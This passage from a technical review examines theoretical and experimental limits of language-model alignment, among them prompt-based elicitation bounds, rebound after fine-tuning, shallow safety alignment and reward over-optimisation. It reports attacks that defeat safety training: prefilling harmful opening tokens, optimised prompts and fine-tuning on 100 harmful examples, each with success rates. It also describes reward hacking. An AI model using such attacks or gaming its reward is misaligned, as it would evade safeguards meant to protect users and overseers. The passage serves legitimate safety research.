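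Standard language models satisfy the conclusion however they are trained. Their last step, the softmax, exponentiates each token's score and rescales the results to sum to one. If all the scores are finite, every token has a positive probability, and so does every string, including pages of random characters. A positive probability therefore doesn't show that a model has learned to do anything harmful. Developers often sample only from the more likely tokens, which gives some outputs zero probability, but the definition excludes this kind of truncation.

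Dutt and colleagues next add a filter that can query the aligned model at most q times per prompt. They state that, for a fixed q, the combined system's harmful rate cannot fall below some positive constant. This is true if the filter has to release one of the q samples, because all of them may be harmful. But if each sample is independently harmful with probability 0.42, the probability that 64 samples are all harmful is only about 10⁻²⁴. The bound does not apply to a filter that recognises harmful outputs and can return a fixed refusal instead.

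Two further theorems concern filters that cannot recognise harmful behaviours. One uses cryptography to hide the harmful feature, as Ball and colleagues did. In the other, the remaining rate of harmful behaviour is proportional to d/m, where d measures the complexity of the harmful set and m is the number of statistical queries, so the rate can approach zero as m grows. Both theorems rely on specially constructed cases.

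In experiments with filters based mainly on keywords, the harmful rate for a small Llama model fell from 0.42 with one query to 0.28 with 16 and 0.26 with 64. For the largest model in the main comparison, the corresponding rates were 0.24, 0.12 and 0.09. If the samples were independent, the probability that all of them were harmful would be much too small to explain these plateaus. Some prompts may have produced harmful answers nearly every time, or the filters may have missed harmful content. The labels also came from keyword rules, so labelling error could explain part of the plateaus. Dutt and colleagues caution that their measured floors are not definitive lower bounds, and they do not claim that alignment is impossible.

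### When "not zero" matters

A probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, like the earlier floor of 2 × 10⁻¹⁸, has no practical importance if it stays that low. But an answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰ after one prompt may be likely after another. The support theorem applies to each prompt separately, so it can't show how much changing the prompt affects an answer's probability.

### Text as evidence

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, address this with a framework called Behavior Expectation Bounds. For a given behaviour, such as politeness, each sentence has a score between −1 and 1, and the model's score is the average for the next sentence it would write. They then describe the model's distribution over whole texts as a mixture:

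P(s) = α · P₋(s) + (1 − α) · P₊(s)

Here P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ is a well-behaved one, and α is the initial weight on P₋. It is as if a hidden coin flip chose one of two writers, who then wrote the entire text. Someone who sees only the text can't see the coin, but can infer from the writing which author is more likely. By Bayes' rule, after a text s,

odds of P₋ = α/(1 − α) · P₋(s)/P₊(s)

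The probability that the model writes a given next sentence is the average of the probabilities under the two components, weighted by these odds. Text that fits P₋ better than P₊ raises the odds of P₋ without changing the network's parameters.

The rate of increase depends on a number β. For text drawn from P₋, however long, the KL divergence between the two components' predictions for the next sentence must average more than β nats. This divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio P₋/P₊, so n sentences add more than βn to the logarithm of the odds on average. Each sentence therefore multiplies the odds by about exp(β) or more. If α is small, the odds start at about α and become even when

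α · exp(βn) = 1, which gives n = ln(1/α)/β

If α is one in a million, ln(1/α) is about 13.8. If β is 0.5, each sentence multiplies the odds by about 1.65, so they become even after about 28 sentences.

| Sentences of text | Growth in the odds | Weight on P₋ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| 10 | 148 | 0.00015 |
| 20 | 22,000 | 0.022 |
| 28 | 1.2 million | 0.55 |
| 40 | 485 million | 0.998 |

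The theorem also requires P₋ to have an average score of at most some negative number γ after any preceding text. Then, for every ε above zero, some text of length (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)/β brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. With ε = 0.1, the example needs about 35 sentences. The proof that such a text exists requires only that the average log-ratio over texts from P₋ exceeds βn, because at least one text must reach the average. By also assuming a limit on how much the log-ratio varies, Wolf and colleagues show that most sufficiently long texts from P₋ have the same effect.

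The required length depends on the logarithm of α, so making the bad component extremely rare gives little protection. With α = 10⁻⁴⁰ and the same β, the odds become even after 184 sentences. Other defences also only increase this length. Choosing the best of 1,000 responses adds ln(1,000)/β, or about 14 sentences. Under some extra assumptions, a preset instruction to behave well adds an amount roughly proportional to its own length.

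### The experiments on Llama 2

Nobody knows how to extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used substitutes. They treated a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat, fine-tuned to express disagreeable attitudes, as P₋ and the unmodified chat model as P₊. They estimated β from the divergence between the two models at about 20 nats per sentence, far higher than in the example above.

They then gave the unmodified model text written by the fine-tuned copy. As the text grew longer, the model's predictions approached the copy's. A fitted curve put the point of even odds at about three sentences, and the model's behaviour deteriorated after a similar length. Adding a standard instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. Across their experiments, which also covered anti-immigration views, they estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30, or α between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹³.

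The same procedure gave a β about five times as large for the RLHF model as for the pretrained model. Wolf and colleagues conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish from good behaviour. They compared only two behaviours and leave the question open. If training reduced α from one in a hundred to one in a hundred million, ln(1/α) would become four times as large. If β also became five times as large, the text needed would be a fifth shorter than before training.

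The agreement on three sentences supports the theory only weakly, because the fine-tuned copy is not a component of the original model, and because almost any account of text prediction would also imply that a run of disagreeable statements makes another one more likely.

### Testing the mixture assumptions

The theorem requires a component that stays badly behaved after any text and remains distinguishable from the other component. Splitting a distribution into two components isn't enough, because any distribution is a mixture of two copies of itself, for which β is zero and text never favours either copy. A positive probability of bad behaviour doesn't guarantee a suitable component. Suppose a model produces a harmful sentence one time in a million whatever text comes before it, so that no prompt changes its behaviour. The probability of n harmful sentences in a row is 10⁻⁶ⁿ, which eventually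 falls below any fixed α, so the model cannot contain a persistently harmful component. The theorem therefore doesn't follow from support preservation, although the paper's abstract refers to "any behavior that has a finite probability".

There is evidence that real language models respond to earlier text in a roughly Bayesian way. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) fitted a Bayesian formula to how models learn from examples in a prompt. The formula accurately predicted the conditions under which behaviours suppressed by post-training would return. This supports the updating rule, but it doesn't show that every unwanted behaviour belongs to a component with a lasting β.

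The frequency of a behaviour in ordinary outputs may also be a poor guide to how easily a prompt can bring it back. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) compares models pretrained on a balanced schedule of aligned and misaligned data with models for which the share of misaligned data rose during pretraining. After fine-tuning on aligned examples only, both groups very rarely produced misaligned text in their free outputs. When researchers probed for it directly, however, the models from the balanced schedule gave it a higher probability.

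The requirement that β stay above zero is equally important. Suppose the nth sentence adds only 0.5/n nats of evidence, because the components become harder to tell apart as the text continues. The total then grows logarithmically, and a component with α = 10⁻⁶ takes roughly a trillion sentences to reach even odds. If the nth sentence adds 0.5/n² nats, the total never exceeds 0.82, and the odds never grow by more than a factor of about 2.3. Wolf and colleagues extend their result to some decaying divergences, but the total evidence must still grow without limit, which measurements over short texts cannot establish.

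The theorem also assumes that the network's weights are frozen and nothing else intervenes, but a developer can retrain the model after finding a text that misleads it, run a separate filter, or adjust the model's internal activations while it writes. For this reason, Wolf and colleagues recommend methods that control the model during use.

Limiting prompt length is a less promising way to avoid this problem. At about 20 tokens per sentence, a context window of a million tokens holds 50,000 sentences. For α = 10⁻⁶, β would have to be below about 0.0003 for the point of even odds to lie beyond that window. A much shorter limit could help, but it would also rule out many legitimate uses.

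### Elasticity

People who can train a model further don't need to rely on prompts, because a small amount of fine-tuning has undone safety training in many experiments. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) attribute this to "elasticity", the tendency of fine-tuned models to return to their pretrained behaviour. They predict that pretrained models resist change, and that a fine-tuned model reverts faster if fine-tuning has changed it more.

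Ji and colleagues' theorem is about data compression. A model that predicts text well can also compress it, because a text to which the model assigns probability p can be encoded in about −log₂ p bits. The theorem treats training as finding one code for all of a model's data, which consists of a large pretraining set, a small alignment set, and an even smaller set added later. Ji and colleagues state that as the later set grows, compression of the alignment data changes about k times as fast as compression of the pretraining data, where k is the size of the pretraining set divided by the size of the alignment set.

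An example shows how this ratio can arise. Suppose the pretraining data contain a million responses to harmful requests, half refusals and half compliant answers. The alignment set adds 1,000 refusals, and the later set adds 100 compliant answers. The later set reduces the share of refusals in the combined data from 50.050% to 50.045%, which lengthens the code for each alignment example by about 0.0001 nats. The average code length for a pretraining example changes by only about a thousandth as much. This is because the pretraining distribution minimizes that average, the combined distribution is very close to it, and small changes near a minimum have almost no effect.

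The example also shows a problem with using the theorem to explain fine-tuning. In the combined data, the 1,000 alignment examples raised the share of refusals from 50% to only 50.05%. In practice, alignment comes after pretraining, and a comparatively small dataset can make a model refuse almost every time. The compression model ignores the order of training, so it leaves out what makes alignment work and can't establish why later training undoes it. Ji and colleagues say the theory's main limitation is another assumption, that the data follow a Pareto distribution (a few common patterns and many rare ones).

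Their experiments provide more direct evidence. To test resistance, they saved three successive versions of each model during fine-tuning, then trained earlier versions on the outputs of later ones and later versions on the outputs of earlier ones. Across three models and three datasets, training later versions on earlier outputs gave the lower loss in all 27 comparisons. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different target texts, so part of the difference may be because the earlier versions' outputs were easier to predict.

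In tests of rebound, models were fine-tuned on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models trained on more of the safe or positive examples started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The initial fall was also faster in larger models and in models with more pretraining data. The size comparison covered models of 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, so it is uncertain whether the trend continues in much larger ones. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) extends the idea to individual examples, arguing that those furthest from the aligned model's predictions contribute most to a return to earlier behaviour.

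### A simpler explanation of the rebound

Some rebound would occur even without a special pull from the pretraining data. Suppose a model refuses a request with probability 0.99. Supervised fine-tuning changes the scores behind its predictions in proportion to the prediction error. The error is 0.01 for another example of refusal and 0.99 for an example of compliance, so the compliant example changes the scores 99 times as much. This asymmetry comes from the model's current confidence, so an example of refusal would have the same outsized effect on a model that complies with probability 0.99.

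*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) derives a more general formula that divides each change in alignment into a driving force from the new data and a rebound force from the model's current predictions. Neither force depends directly on the size of the pretraining set. The rebound is stronger when the model's aligned answers are narrow, with most of the probability on a few ways of answering.

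Experiments on small open models tested these predictions. Misalignment was also easy to reverse, as models trained on misaligned answers returned to better behaviour within a few steps of training on benign data. Further experiments compared safety datasets ranging from a fixed refusal template to answers in many styles. Starting from the same level of safety, models trained on the less varied datasets lost it faster, even when the later training data had nothing to do with safety.

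In the same experiments, Huang and colleagues trained models in one direction, reversed the training until their scores matched the pretrained baseline, and then repeated the original training. Models with more initial training relearned the behaviour faster, although all had similar scores before the last stage. Elasticity doesn't explain this difference. The earlier training had evidently left a trace that the scores did not measure. Faster relearning could help developers restore alignment, but a model may also quickly relearn bad behaviour that later training seemed to have removed.

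Huang and colleagues' theory covers supervised fine-tuning on limited data and assumes that the way examples influence one another stays fairly stable. They could not measure the two forces directly in language models, so their experiments test only the predicted pattern. Their results still make the size of the pretraining set a less convincing explanation and suggest that varied safety data can slow the reversal.

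### Safety training and the first few tokens

A harmful response can be rare even if the model is likely to complete it once it has begun. The probability of the response is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Safety training can divide the first probability by a million and leave the second unchanged. This makes the response a million times rarer in ordinary use, but if something other than the model supplies the first token, the rest is as likely as it was before training.

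In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that safety training changed Llama 2 and Gemma, an open model family from Google, largely in the first few tokens of their answers. They measured the KL divergence between each aligned model and its base model at every position in a set of harmful answers, and it was much higher in the first few tokens than later on. They call this shallow safety alignment.

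Making the base models begin their answers with a refusal was enough to make them appear safe. On a benchmark of 330 harmful requests, the Llama base model gave harmful answers 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% of the time when its answers had to begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma, the same opening reduced the rate from 85.4% to 1.0%. After pretraining, the models already tended to continue a refusal once it had begun, so safety training could achieve most of its effect by making such openings more likely.

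When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the aligned Llama model's rate of harmful answers rose from near zero to 42.1%. With 40 tokens, it rose to 57.0%. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised the rate from 1.5% to 87.9% in six steps, and it changed the model's predictions most in the first few tokens.

Ordinary training data help explain the pattern. People writing sample answers rarely begin by giving harmful instructions and then refuse to continue. In RLHF, the model is scored on its own answers, and once these reliably start with a refusal, training almost never covers the later part of a harmful answer.

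*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a theorem on why training has little effect on the later tokens of a refusal. Once a refusal has begun, the base model can already predict much of the rest, which leaves little error for training to correct. If the model gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at those positions is less than C · √(2ε), where C is an upper bound on how sensitive the network's scores are to its parameters. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.14C.

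When Lyu and colleagues measured two Llama base models, however, the probability of the next token levelled off at around 0.5. That corresponds to ε = 0.5 and a bound of C, which implies no reduction. They treat the measurements as support for a softer version of their assumption. The qualitative explanation is still plausible because later tokens were more predictable than early ones, but the theorem doesn't show how large the effect is in these models.

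### Making safety training deeper

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes shallow alignment to limitations inherent in training models to write one token at a time. But Qi and colleagues substantially deepened Llama's alignment while still training it this way. They fine-tuned it on 256 examples, and half the time the answer began with up to 100 harmful tokens before changing to a refusal. To preserve the model's usefulness, they also included ordinary requests. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers before and after this training.

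| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised text added to prompts, first benchmark | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Optimised text added to prompts, second benchmark | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| Varied sampling settings, first benchmark | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling settings, second benchmark | 84.3 | 1.0 |

The protection only slightly reduced the model's win rate against a reference model on ordinary requests, from 51.8% to 49.5%. But the protection was incomplete, particularly against optimised prompts.

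This kind of recovery also affects whether the mixture theorem applies. Suppose that after every possible text, a model wrote a harmless sentence with a probability of at least 97%. The probability of n harmful sentences in a row would then be at most 0.03ⁿ, so no persistently harmful component could have a positive weight. The model could still produce harmful output, but no prompt could make such output likely. Qi and colleagues' results with supplied openings come close to 97% on average, but they cover a small sample of texts, and the optimised prompts show that the guarantee does not hold for every text.

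More recent methods also change the model's predictions further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes staged training on preferences that suppressed unsafe responses about three times as much in total as standard direct preference optimisation. Between tokens 20 and 100, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports a high KL divergence from the base model throughout responses to safety prompts and a low one on general prompts. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses the user's intent before it answers. Its predictions differ from the base model's throughout the assessment and gradually return towards them after the decision. In such a model, a small divergence late in the answer need not mean that safety training was shallow, because the model made its decision earlier.

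A model may also hold information about harm that its next-token probabilities do not reveal. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal activations differ more clearly between harmful and harmless responses as the response gets longer. The difference is clearest when researchers insert the markers that normally open the assistant's turn and read the activations there. Developers could use this difference to stop a harmful answer partway through.

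None of this prevents someone from fine-tuning the safety behaviour away. Because their recovery training still left the model vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful data, Qi and colleagues tested a fine-tuning objective that strongly penalises changes to the first five tokens. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time with this objective, compared with 88.9% under standard fine-tuning. The rates for Gemma were 1.9% and 81.6%. On three ordinary tasks, the constrained models mostly performed about as well as the standard ones, although Llama's accuracy on school mathematics problems was 37.4% instead of 41.7%. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can impose such an objective, but anyone who has the weights can train without it.

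## Optimising an imperfect reward

Post-training can also raise the proxy reward at the expense of true quality. This over-optimisation is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Theorists have asked which proxies can mislead, and how much true quality a model gains or loses when training optimises such a proxy.

### When a proxy can mislead

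Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, use "reward hacking" for cases in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward, and unhackable otherwise.

In one example, a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable, because it never scores a combination with fewer clean rooms above one with more. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together.

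The first proxy is safe only if the robot doesn't act at random. A robot that cleans the attic half the time, and otherwise does nothing, averages 0.5 on both rewards. A robot that always cleans just the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, two rewards are unhackable over all stochastic policies only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives every policy the same value. The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so the value under each reward increases steadily in one direction through the space of these frequencies. If the directions for two rewards differ, some small change of policy raises the value under one and lowers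 it under the other, so the pair is hackable.

The argument needs only a small region in which policies can vary in every direction, so restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help. Restricting it to a finite list of policies does help, because a second theorem states that every reward then has a non-trivial unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem by adding the condition that the policies' frequencies must not all lie on one line. It also proves a version of the first theorem for agents that plan with an inaccurate model of their environment, but finds that finite lists offer no similar guarantee for these agents.

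A network whose weights have finite precision can represent only finitely many policies, so the second theorem technically covers language models. But the theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists and gives no reason to expect that a learned reward will be one.

The first theorem is also weaker than it may sound, because a single pair of policies is enough to make two rewards hackable, even if the difference is tiny or no training run would ever find either policy. The definition even counts policies with a low proxy reward and a high true reward, such as a dishwashing robot that solves climate change. Skalse and colleagues write that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They still conclude that people should treat a learned reward as an aid to training and validate the resulting policy before using it.

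### Small errors and strong optimisation

A more practical hope is that a sufficiently accurate reward will do little harm, but it is not obvious how to measure accuracy. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* points out that two rewards can be an arbitrarily small distance apart and still rank all policies in opposite orders. For example, one might give 0.001 for honesty and 0 for lying, while the other gives 0 for honesty and 0.001 for lying. The agenda also lists a paper by Fluri and colleagues with the subtitle *Low Training Error Does Not Guarantee Low Regret*, where regret is the true reward lost by optimising the wrong thing.

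A learned reward can be accurate on average and still lead to high regret. Suppose it correctly gives 0.5 to every output except one, which it scores at 1 although the true reward is 0. If the base model produces that output once in a million samples, the average error is 0.000001, and a test on thousands of samples would probably find nothing wrong. But a policy that maximises the learned reward produces only that output, so it earns a true reward of 0 instead of 0.5.

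The KL penalty can prevent this. With a penalty weight b of 0.1, the optimum of the RLHF objective gives the bad output a probability of about 0.00015, but with b = 0.02 the probability is 0.99999. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for bounded rewards and a fixed b, the true reward lost is at most a constant times the root-mean-square error under the base model. The constant depends on b, so a measured error is of little use unless developers also state how hard they will optimise.

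### The largest gain for a given divergence

The trained model's KL divergence from the base model is the usual measure of how hard training has optimised the reward. If the reward is normally distributed under the base model, with standard deviation σ, the largest possible gain in average reward at a divergence of D nats is σ√(2D).

Applying the RLHF optimum's factor, exp(r/b), to a normal distribution leaves its width unchanged and moves its mean up by σ²/b. The KL divergence between two normal distributions of equal width, with means a distance g apart, is g²/(2σ²). Setting this equal to D gives

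g = σ · √(2D)

No other distribution with the same or smaller divergence can achieve a higher expected reward, because it would then also score higher on the RLHF objective, which this one maximises. Doubling the gain in reward requires four times the divergence.

Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to optimise a reward without changing the model's weights. The model writes n outputs, a reward model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. This changes the distribution of outputs the user sees. If ties don't occur, an output that scores higher than a fraction u of the base model's outputs becomes n · uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the chosen outputs gives a KL divergence from the base model of ln n − (n − 1)/n.

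For n = 16, the divergence is about 1.84 nats. The largest possible gain at that divergence is 1.92σ. The average maximum of 16 normal draws is 1.77σ above the mean, so best-of-16 achieves 92% of the limit.

Suppose the proxy is the true reward plus an independent, normally distributed error with the same variance. The proxy's standard deviation is √2 · σ, and its largest gain at 1.84 nats is 2.71σ. Half of that gain is error, because a high score is equally likely to come from the true reward or the error. The true reward rises by 1.35σ at the optimum and by 1.25σ with best-of-16.

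| n | KL divergence (nats) | Largest possible gain | Best-of-n, perfect reward | Best-of-n, half the proxy's variance is error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.13σ | 1.03σ | 0.73σ |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.92σ | 1.77σ | 1.25σ |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.69σ | 2.51σ | 1.77σ |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44σ | 3.24σ | 2.29σ |

The last column never stops rising. Independent error of this kind makes optimisation less efficient, but more optimisation still produces better outputs.

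### Why true quality can fall

The formula for the optimum also implies that the derivative of the average true reward with respect to 1/b is the covariance of the true and proxy rewards among the tuned model's outputs, so the average falls as b shrinks when this covariance is negative. If the proxy's error is independent of the true reward in the base model, it stays independent after tuning, because exp(r/b) splits into one factor for the true reward and one for the error. The covariance then equals the variance of the true reward, which can't be negative. A decline therefore requires the error to depend on the true reward in the base model.

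*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an example with five possible outputs, whose starting probabilities are 0.5, 0.3, 0.16, 0.035 and 0.005. The proxy overrates the two rarest outputs, which have low true reward. The average true reward first rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, because optimisation at first mostly shifts probability among the common outputs, which the proxy ranks well. With stronger optimisation, the average falls to 0.40 as probability moves to the overrated outputs. Selecting the sample with the highest proxy score eventually reduces it to 0.10 as the number of samples grows. With a different proxy, whose largest error is on the most common output, the true reward falls from the start.

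Which outputs the reward model gets wrong matters at least as much as how many it gets wrong. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) finds that errors among the best outputs largely determine how performance changes with divergence. A reward model that correctly ranks roughly the top 40% of outputs does nearly as well as a perfect one. An error rate averaged over ordinary outputs is a poor measure of accuracy on the best ones.

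### Heavy-tailed errors

Even when errors in the proxy reward are independent of the true reward, optimisation can increase nearly only the errors if extreme errors are common enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the base model, policies exist with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model.

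Suppose the proxy reward's error exceeds x with probability 1/x², for x above 1. Errors above 10,000 then occur once in 100 million outputs. A policy that produces such outputs once in a thousand times, and otherwise behaves like the base model, raises the average proxy reward by about 20. Its KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.01 nats, because the change affects so few outputs. With a normally distributed reward and σ = 1, the same gain would take 200 nats. Despite the higher proxy reward, 99.9% of the policy's outputs are no better than before, and the other 0.1% are no better on average if the error is independent of quality.

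Reducing the KL penalty instead makes quality grow without limit if the reward's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality itself is light-tailed and has no upper limit. Whether the penalty protects quality therefore depends on extreme outputs that testers will almost never see.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were approximately normal. Scores on random tokens also looked light-tailed for one model and were ambiguous for the other. They then searched for high-scoring inputs. If 1% of a policy's outputs were the best input from this search, its divergence would be more than 13 nats and its gain only about 0.02. This is far from the catastrophic case, although the search might have missed better inputs.

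The theorem proves that bad policies exist within a small divergence, not that training finds them. It also requires unbounded rewards, whereas a reward model with a limited context window has finitely many inputs and therefore a highest score. Developers can also cap the reward at a much lower value. But Kwa and colleagues think that independence fails in practice, so light tails alone don't guarantee good results.

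### An exact limit, estimated in advance

Monteiro Paes and colleagues remove the assumption of a normal distribution. They prove that for any reward with a well-defined optimum t, and any base model p,

largest gain = b · [ KL(t ‖ p) + KL(p ‖ t) ]

The sum in brackets is called the Jeffreys divergence. To prove the result, we rearrange the formula for t to get r(y) = b · ln( t(y)/p(y) ) + b · ln Z, then average this under t and under p and subtract the second average from the first. For the France prompt with b = 0.5, tuning raised the probability of answering from 0.2 to 0.649, which raised the average reward by 0.449. The two divergences are 0.475 and 0.424, and half their sum is also 0.449.

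When rewards are normally distributed, the new formula gives the same result as the rule that gains grow with the square root of the KL divergence, because both divergences then equal D and b is σ/√(2D). The formula corrects that rule for other distributions, although Monteiro Paes and colleagues present it as disproving the rule.

Its main practical advantage is that developers can estimate the limit before training. They draw outputs from the base model, score them, and give each a weight proportional to exp(r/b). The weighted average score minus the plain average estimates the largest gain at that b. Developers can estimate the divergence from the same samples. Fewer than a thousand samples per prompt were typically enough, though small values of b needed more. Reweighting n samples can't represent a divergence above ln n, which is about 9.2 nats for 10,000 samples, so the method can't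 predict the effect of training that moves the model far from the base model's usual outputs.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested the limit with a one-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts and a seven-billion-parameter model that had to answer harmful prompts safely. Best-of-n stayed close to the limit for values of n up to 10,000. Two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, remained well below it at every divergence, even after an extensive search for good settings, so something other than the limit restrained them in these experiments. The researchers scored the models with the same reward that the methods optimised, so the results show how efficiently each method optimised that reward, not whether people would like the outputs.

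### Measuring over-optimisation

To find out what happens to true quality, researchers need a true reward that they can measure many thousands of times, and human judgements are too expensive for this. The standard solution, from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), is to use a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, with six billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Gao and colleagues trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels, then optimised language models against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

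The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the gold score:

Best-of-n: d · (α − β · d)

Reinforcement learning: d · (α − β · ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. For best-of-n, the curve peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form using values of n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). Larger proxy models had smaller β, so the gold score declined more slowly. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence.

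The term α · d has the square-root form that the normal model predicts. The β term, which causes the decline, comes from fitting curves to data. Gao and colleagues use the calculation for independent errors to show that such errors can't explain a decline. They suggest that optimisation moves outputs away from the text the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were always better in that text, for example, the reward model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. This explanation matches the condition for a decline, but it doesn't predict where the peak will be.

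The form of the curve is also less certain than a good fit suggests. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train no separate reward model. The best-of-n curve, a quadratic in d, fitted these methods about equally well.

### Measurements from 2026

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one. In their model, each possible response has an independent, normally distributed reward, and a random fraction f of responses is relevant to any given prompt. With M comparisons and a divergence of at most D, the largest possible gain is

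σ · √( 2 · min( D, ln(1 + 2fM) ) )

The term with D is the earlier limit. The other term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the labels give no information about the rest. A policy can at best choose the best relevant response among those 2M, and the expected maximum of many normal draws grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Optimising much beyond ln(fM) nats therefore has no further benefit.

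For the test, a 70-billion-parameter model supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). Aouad and colleagues trained proxies of three sizes and measured the highest gold score that each could produce. With the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The √(ln M) fit is impressive for such a simple theoretical model, in which learning about one response gives no information about any other. However, a curve based on ln M explained 99.0%, and fitted marginally better for the smallest proxy when the labels were noisy. Each curve also had two fitted constants, so the test supports slow growth but doesn't confirm the size of the limit. Over this range, 500 times as much data raises √(ln M) by only 40%.

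Other results show how much the theory leaves out. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge creative writing. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before choosing between two stories, while others gave only the answer. The reasoning judges agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed set of human-written stories. But when the judges were used to train other models, the answer-only judges led to a higher peak gold score in seven of eight matched comparisons. Even for a single reasoning judge, training with a version that had 79.2% accuracy produced a better writer than training with a later version that had 82.3%.

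These rankings depend on the gold model, which was an answer-only judge from the same model family. A different model compared 80 pairs of stories and picked the one from answer-only training 42 times, which is inconclusive. The two types of judge also learned by different methods, so the experiment doesn't show that reasoning caused the difference. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only run began with the same line, which suggests that the gold score is an incomplete measure of good writing. The evidence is stronger that accuracy on a fixed set doesn't determine success in training, and it agrees with the theory about rare errors.

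A weaker KL penalty sometimes helped. When Raychev and colleagues reduced it from 0.1 to 0.002, the peak gold score rose from 357 to 1,122 on a scale like the one used for chess ratings. Those runs evidently stayed mostly in the range where more optimisation still raises the gold score. Theory correctly describes how gains slow as optimisation continues, but nobody can yet calculate from a new reward model where the gold score will peak.

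### Stopping early

If quality rises and then falls, developers can stop optimising near the peak, but to find it they need an independent measure of quality, such as fresh human judgements of each version. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, and didn't raise the score at any given divergence.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove a version of this for highly capable agents. They show that a reward which stays safe under unlimited optimisation must contain a minimum amount of information about what people want. This minimum is a number that grows as safe outcomes become rarer, divided by the highest chance of achieving any particular outcome. They also show that, under a mild condition, some choice of reward and some limited amount of optimisation can beat an uninformed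 policy, however little information the reward contains. They call this second result Goldilocks' Law.

Marklund and colleagues' theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so knowing that one disaster is bad doesn't help predict the value of a similar one. Even under this assumption, the minimum amount of information required can be small. If optimising an irrelevant reward scores about 0.001, the safety threshold is 0.5, and no outcome has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being achievable, the formula gives a minimum of about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Marklund and colleagues get millions of terabytes by assuming that it takes terabytes to specify one safe outcome, which would make safe outcomes extraordinarily rare. They extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes, but the groups must still be independent of one another.

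### Reward ensembles and fresh feedback

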